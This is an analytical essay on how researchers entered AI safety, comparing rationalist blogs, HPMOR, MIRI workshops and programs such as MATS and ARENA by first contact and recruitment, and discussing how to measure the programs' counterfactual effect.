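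Admissions that make the writer look worse deserve more trust, because few people would invent them to impress strangers. Soares confessed he feared that he had only been pretending to want to save the world because he liked the story. Wise admitted that group identity had driven her thinking more than logic had, and that her annoyance with "AI people" could have alerted her to this. But both were writing for readers who admire honesty about one's own biases, and Wise's post got 270 points on the EA Forum.

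People who weren't persuaded by the arguments have much less reason to explain themselves. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher who studies the inner workings of models, told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that academics were suspicious of the field in the way people are of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". An academic who felt that way would go back to work rather than explain why. McLean acknowledged that everyone invited to the 17 interviews already accepted to some degree that AI could threaten human survival.

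*How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a rare exception. Its author, a data scientist who helped run an EA group in Finland, began writing it in 2022, soon after a confusing conversation with two friends, so parts of it draw on recent memory. She had first encountered AI safety in 2016, in a role-playing game based on a thought experiment, almost certainly Yudkowsky's, about an AI that talks its way out of confinement. She enjoyed the game but thought the experiment was pointless. After she joined the EA group, she told herself at various times that she didn't know enough to have an opinion, that she wasn't talented enough to help, and that other risks were more likely. Then she noticed that catastrophes seemed likely to her only when she knew nothing about the field involved.

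She eventually read *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* and took a course on AI safety, but she still couldn't make up her mind, partly because she was afraid of deciding that AI risk didn't matter. She liked the EA community, and many people in it cared about the subject. Others with the same fear may have dealt with it by agreeing that AI risk mattered, and they would probably remember being convinced by the argument.

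## Which channels produced the people who stayed?

Fifteen people who entered AI safety with some help from the rationalist community left enough of a record to compare their paths step by step. Justin Shovelain, the earliest of them, began reading about AI risk around 2003, partly on SL4. He chose university courses in computer science, mathematics and physics because he thought they would help him reduce existential risk. He later contacted the Singularity Institute, joined its fellows program and gave up his PhD.

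The last column gives each person's latest dated position, which for some is several years old.

| Person | First contact | What persuaded them | What recruited them | Main posts since 2014 | Latest dated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Overcoming Bias, 2008 | The Sequences | MIRI workshop, 2013 | MIRI researcher, then executive director | President of MIRI (2025) |
| Paul Christiano | LessWrong, by 2010 | Not documented | MIRI workshop, 2012 | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center, US AI Safety Institute | Alignment Research Center and OpenAI Foundation board (2026) |
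| Luke Muehlhauser | LessWrong, 2010 | I. J. Good's paragraph | Internship at the Singularity Institute, 2011 | MIRI, Open Philanthropy | AI grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (about 2025) |
| Katja Grace | People worried about AI, probably by 2009 | The same people | Visiting fellowships | AI Impacts | Writing on AI risk (2026) |
| Justin Shovelain | SL4, about 2003 | Not documented | Singularity Institute fellowship | Convergence, which he co-founded | Convergence (about 2022) |
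| Ramana Kumar | LessWrong or Overcoming Bias, 2008 | The Sequences | MIRI workshop | DeepMind | DeepMind (about 2022) |
| Victoria Krakovna | Rationalist writing, by 2011 | Friends from a workshop | Puerto Rico conference, 2015 | Future of Life Institute, DeepMind | Google DeepMind (2025) |
| Scott Garrabrant | LessWrong, by 2013 | Not documented | Meetup, then visits to MIRI | MIRI | MIRI (2023) |
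| John Wentworth | Rationalist community, by about 2013 | Posts on agents | MIRI summer program and a grant, 2018 | Independent research | Independent research (2025) |
| Evan Hubinger | The Sequences, about 2015 | Not documented | MIRI staff at an EA conference | MIRI, Anthropic | Anthropic (2025) |
| Neel Nanda | HPMOR, about 2013 | LessWrong, then a year of internships | The same internships | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind (2025) |
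| Alex Turner | News story, 2014 | *Superintelligence* and further reading | Internship at Berkeley, 2018 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind (2024) |
| Sonia Joseph | HPMOR, at 14 | Not documented | Not documented | Research on vision models | The same (2025) |
| William Saunders | Rationalist and EA writing, in college | Not documented | MIRI summer program | Ought, OpenAI | OpenAI (about 2022) |
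| Jessica Taylor | Not documented | Not documented | CFAR workshop, 2015 | MIRI | Critic of MIRI and CFAR (2021) |

Grace's date comes from *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. Its writer, probably Grace, reports having been near the middle of the field since at least 2009. Steinhardt and Leike are missing because neither has explained how he first heard of AI risk, and Salamon and Critch are missing because they ran the channels. The record for Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Weinstein-Raun covers little more than a workshop and a job at MIRI.

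### First contact and recruitment give different rankings

Twelve of the fifteen people pass the ten-year test for lasting contributors. Joseph and Saunders may also qualify, but the dates of their first contact are unclear. The fifteenth, Taylor, left MIRI.

| Channel | Lasting contributors by first contact | Lasting contributors by recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalist blogs and the Sequences | 7 | 0 |
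| HPMOR | 1 | 0 |
| SL4 | 1 | 0 |
| Conversation | 1 | 0 |
| Meetups | 0 | 1 |
| Stays at the Singularity Institute | 0 | 3 |
| MIRI workshops and summer programs | 0 | 4 |
| Channels outside the community | 1 | 4 |
| Not documented | 1 | 0 |

Blogs were by far the most common first contact, but they recruited nobody. MIRI's workshops and summer programs recruited four people, as many as all the channels outside the community combined. Nobody in the table got a position just by reading. Someone had to meet them or see their work before offering one, even if their posts were a large part of the reason for the offer.

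Two of these classifications are debatable. Christiano may have heard of AI risk somewhere else before 2010, and there is no record of how much Grace's visits contributed to her later support. Without those two people, the blogs still account for the most first contacts, with six. Workshops and summer programs drop to three recruits, still the most of any rationalist channel but one fewer than the channels outside the community.

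HPMOR scores low in both columns, partly because neither includes cases where it was an intermediate step on someone's route into AI safety. It reminded Soares of LessWrong, and Turner read it two years after he had scrolled past a news story about AI. Including Joseph would raise its count to two.

Nine of the twelve entered the field through MIRI or its staff, but by the latest dates in the table only Soares and Garrabrant still worked there. The rest had moved to AI companies, funders or their own projects. MIRI had only a handful of researchers, but it was unusually important as an entry point.

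That figure may be too high, because MIRI and CFAR wrote up many of the people they had helped. Someone who read LessWrong in 2011 and took a government job ten years later would be much harder to find. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes for years, and that writings on AI risk had influenced many of them long before. If he is right, the table misses many people the blogs reached, and its seven names understate the blogs' influence.

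### Why a count is not a rate

A count of recruits leaves out the people who went through a channel without joining the field. Three guests joined Yudkowsky at MIRI's first research workshop in 2012, and one of them, Christiano, is among the twelve lasting contributors. One in three is a very high rate, but three guests are too few to show much. HPMOR had a huge audience, and nearly all of its readers just wanted a good story.

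Even with better numbers, comparing the rates would be misleading, because workshops chose from people whom the reading had already found. Suppose that 200,000 people read a story online, and 400 of them go on to read about AI risk and become convinced that it matters. The organizers of a workshop invite 40 of those 400. Ten years later, the results are as follows:

| Group | People | Still in the field | Rate |
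|---|---|---|---|
| All readers of the story | 200,000 | 28 | 0.014% |
| Convinced readers who attended the workshop | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Convinced readers who did not attend | 360 | 18 | 5% |

The workshop's rate is nearly 1,800 times the story's, but workshops would soon run out of people to invite if nobody wrote anything. A donor who compared only these rates would miss this and fund only workshops.

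A fairer comparison is between the people who attended and the convinced readers who did not. This reduces the workshop's advantage to a factor of five, which is still too high because the organizers presumably invited the most promising people. If the 40 attendees would have had a 15% chance of staying in the field without the workshop, six of the ten who stayed would have done so anyway, and the workshop added four.

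The story's count also needs correcting. If half of the 28 would have heard about AI risk some other way and stayed, the story added 14 people, compared with the workshop's 4, despite its far worse rate. The two figures can't be summed to 18, because some people may have needed both the story and the workshop.

All these numbers are invented, and different ones could put the workshop ahead. Most of the figures needed to do the calculation for the real channels are missing. Nobody knows how many HPMOR readers became convinced that AI was dangerous, or how many of those readers applied to a workshop. The fellowships would be easier to study, because someone could find the fifteen LessWrong users who lived in the Santa Clara house in the summer of 2009 and ask what they do now.

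### People who left or turned critical

In its case studies, CFAR presented Jessica Taylor, who had a master's degree in computer science from Stanford, as one of its successes. A press article copied on Longterm Wiki reports that she had a psychotic break two years after MIRI hired her. In 2021 she wrote on LessWrong about her experience at and around MIRI and CFAR, and others then came forward with their own accounts.

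Readers disagreed about the cause. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor wrote that her post had more than 200 points until Scott Alexander commented that she had left out another person's influence on her. Her post then fell to 61 points, while his comment reached 382. Judging by the votes, LessWrong users found Alexander more convincing, but most of them had no way of knowing what had happened. Someone on MIRI's side replied that her research was valuable and accepted that she was reporting her memories truthfully.

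Taylor would look like a success in a 2016 count and a loss in a 2021 count. Other people who came in through the early channels may have left without anyone recording it, because people who leave have no reason to update an old success story. Taylor's criticism of an employer and its community doesn't mean she stopped caring about AI risk. Joseph also criticized the community and kept doing technical research.

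It can also be hard to decide whether someone has left. In 2024 MATS, a fellowship that pairs newer AI safety researchers with mentors, asked its alumni what they were working on. Three who had finished the full program said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. But according to MATS, one of the three described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. This person would count as having left under a strict definition, but not under one that includes anyone at a company with a safety team.

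### Who would have come anyway?

A program can't observe how its participants' careers would have gone without it, but it can compare them with the applicants it nearly accepted. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programs by an evaluator new to the field, found that none had published such a comparison. The programs that discussed their effect on careers had only asked participants about it.

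According to the audit, placing a graduate adds someone to the field only if the graduate would not have joined it without the program and the employer would not have found someone equally good.

Early recruits were probably harder for employers to replace than graduates of research programs are now. Soares thought that if a researcher had not joined MIRI, it would not have hired someone else instead. The audit cites an estimate that research programs will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, so an organization that misses one junior candidate can usually find another.

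It is harder to judge whether the early recruits would have entered AI safety without help. Soares had already come across the community's writing several times and was looking for a way to improve the world. Shovelain had planned his degree around existential risk before he contacted the Institute. Both might well have entered the field some other way. Muehlhauser and Garrabrant were also very interested, but neither had thought of applying, and an invitation or a visit seems to have made more difference to them. Without it, they might still have joined, only later.

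MATS has the same difficulty with people who were already determined to enter the field. In one of its surveys, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and the audit suggested that these people were the most likely to have entered the field anyway. A MATS representative replied that the program mainly aimed to speed up careers. That is a reasonable aim, but getting someone into a job six months sooner achieves less than recruiting someone who would never have entered the field.

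ARENA, a five-week course in London on technical skills for AI safety, reported that six of the 26 participants in its summer 2026 course had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up by the end. All six had received their offers before the course began. If ARENA had published only the number of jobs, readers would have credited the course with all six.

The audit's proposed method was to compare applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it. Their scores would be almost the same, so any large difference in their careers 18 months later would probably come from the program. Programs already have the scores, and public profiles often show where people work. Programs would still need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the data. Most cohorts are too small for a reliable result, so several programs would have to pool their data.

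MIRI could have used the applicants its summer program rejected as a comparison group, but a blog can't do anything similar because no one records who came close to reading it but didn't.

### Krueger, Russell, Amodei and Shah

David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, entered AI research because he was worried about human extinction, but the blogs didn't bring him in. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalled that in 2007 a fellow student at Reed College, a fan of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, convinced him that creating AI would be the most important event in history. Krueger thought it was at least a century away. In late 2012, while giving up on a career in music, he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks. A demonstration of a network writing text one character at a time impressed him, and he began to expect human-level AI in a couple of decades.

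Krueger's reason for worrying also differed from the one Soares found in the Sequences. He thought competition would drive people to replace themselves with machines bit by bit, as it already drove them to do other things nobody wanted. He knew that people in "obscure corners of the internet" were making similar arguments, which he thought were pretty good, but he was never quite convinced that a superintelligent AI would necessarily want to take over.

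When Krueger began a master's degree at Montreal in 2013, he expected to find that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing people, or hadn't really thought about it. Most hadn't thought about it. After *Superintelligence* came out, he argued with his lab in an email thread of 66 replies, 21 of them his. He pointed his colleagues to interviews with AI researchers that he had recently found on LessWrong's wiki, so the site helped him make his case after he had joined the field.

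As far as Krueger knows, he was the second person to enter the field of AI largely out of fear of extinction, after Owain Evans, who later supervised his internship. Shovelain's course choices around 2003 make that doubtful, unless "the field of AI" means mainstream machine learning. Still, Krueger came to AI safety before 2014 by combining a general worry about society with technical evidence. This route mattered, because he went on to initiate the 2023 statement in which leading AI experts warned of extinction.

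Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was an established researcher long before the blogs existed. The textbook's first edition, published in the mid-1990s, included the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. Krueger recalls him speaking publicly about the danger within about a year of the publication of *Superintelligence*. In 2016 Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner and Nanda later interned. CHAI recruited people who had already read rationalist writing, but it also introduced some people to those ideas. Vael Gates, a neuroscience student, came to CHAI through an interest in how people think, and learned about effective altruism, the rationalist community and AI safety there.

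Dario Amodei's route is much less clear. He introduced a friend to utilitarianism in high school and recommended GiveWell to the same friend in 2009, so he cared about doing as much good as possible before he took part in Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011. Neither fact shows how he first came across AI risk. He could have read LessWrong, heard about the subject through GiveWell or thought of it himself. He belongs with the undocumented cases, although people often connect Anthropic with the rationalist community.

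Rohin Shah came to AI safety through effective altruism and a university. He started his PhD working on program synthesis, which means getting computers to write programs. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, he moved to CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important. Introducing him on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in December 2018, Lucas Perry said Shah had been working with effective altruism for several years. Shah also ran EA groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington, and later joined DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. These sources don't include the argument that convinced him.

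Only Krueger has given a detailed account, and he knew of arguments like the rationalists' before he joined the field. Shah's EA groups belonged to a movement that overlapped with the rationalist community. Their cases show that people could enter the field through other channels, but not that it would have grown as it did without the blogs.

### How newcomers arrive now

Applying for the Institute's visiting fellowships had required only a short email. In 2026, about 2,200 people applied for the summer MATS program, up from 1,184 four cohorts earlier, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that 126 of them, or 5.7%, received offers. In summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants.

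Applicants now go through a far more elaborate selection process than people did at the house in Santa Clara. MATS (2026) reports that a language model first screened applicants' backgrounds and helped score their skills. In the main research track, roughly the top 600 could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

Applicants who had already spent time in the community had little advantage. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* measured how well the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had previously done, such as courses and research programs, predicted whether a mentor would rank them. When an applicant ranked by a mentor was compared with one whom nobody ranked, the ranked applicant had done more kinds of activity about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance.

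Sharing the field's priorities mattered more. MATS asked applicants to put several AI risks in order and compared their answers with its own. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth that agreed most with MATS, and 3.8% of those in the fifth that agreed least. Applicants could have learned those priorities from LessWrong, but also from a university course or a podcast. Their answers may also reflect general knowledge or careful reading of MATS's website.

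Personal connections still help. A reference from someone at an AI safety organization was more strongly linked to being ranked than any other kind of reference. Alex Altair, who recently chose people for a small research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. Muehlhauser and Soares benefited from the same preference when the field was much smaller.

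Programs look for applicants in more places than they used to. MATS advertised its summer 2026 program on a mailing list for linguists, offering a $15,000 stipend and housing. ARENA wanted people who already knew something about AI safety, so it used the 80,000 Hours job board, its own mailing list and established channels in the field. It received 571 applications, and 27 people started the course. Of the 26 who finished, eight were doctoral students and eight already had work or fellowships in AI safety. Only one was working as a software engineer, as Soares had been when he found MIRI.

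The rationalist channels still exist. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication among the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey, at 45%. Transformer describes the site as a de facto gathering place for alignment researchers, and reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings and HPMOR with helping them decide to join the field. Those researchers mostly entered years ago, so their accounts are weak evidence of what draws in people applying in 2026.

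Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, sought about $2 million in *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, mostly for the site and related projects. It had also built the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and its Berkeley venue, Lighthaven, had hosted more than 35 programs and large events in a year. A newcomer can easily attend a course advertised on LessWrong, publish a first paper there and visit Lighthaven without ever reading the Sequences.

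These figures from MATS and ARENA don't show where applicants first heard of AI risk. MATS already asks applicants how long they have been involved and what they have done, so it could easily add that question. With more than 2,000 applicants, it could then compare each channel's share of applicants with its share of those admitted.
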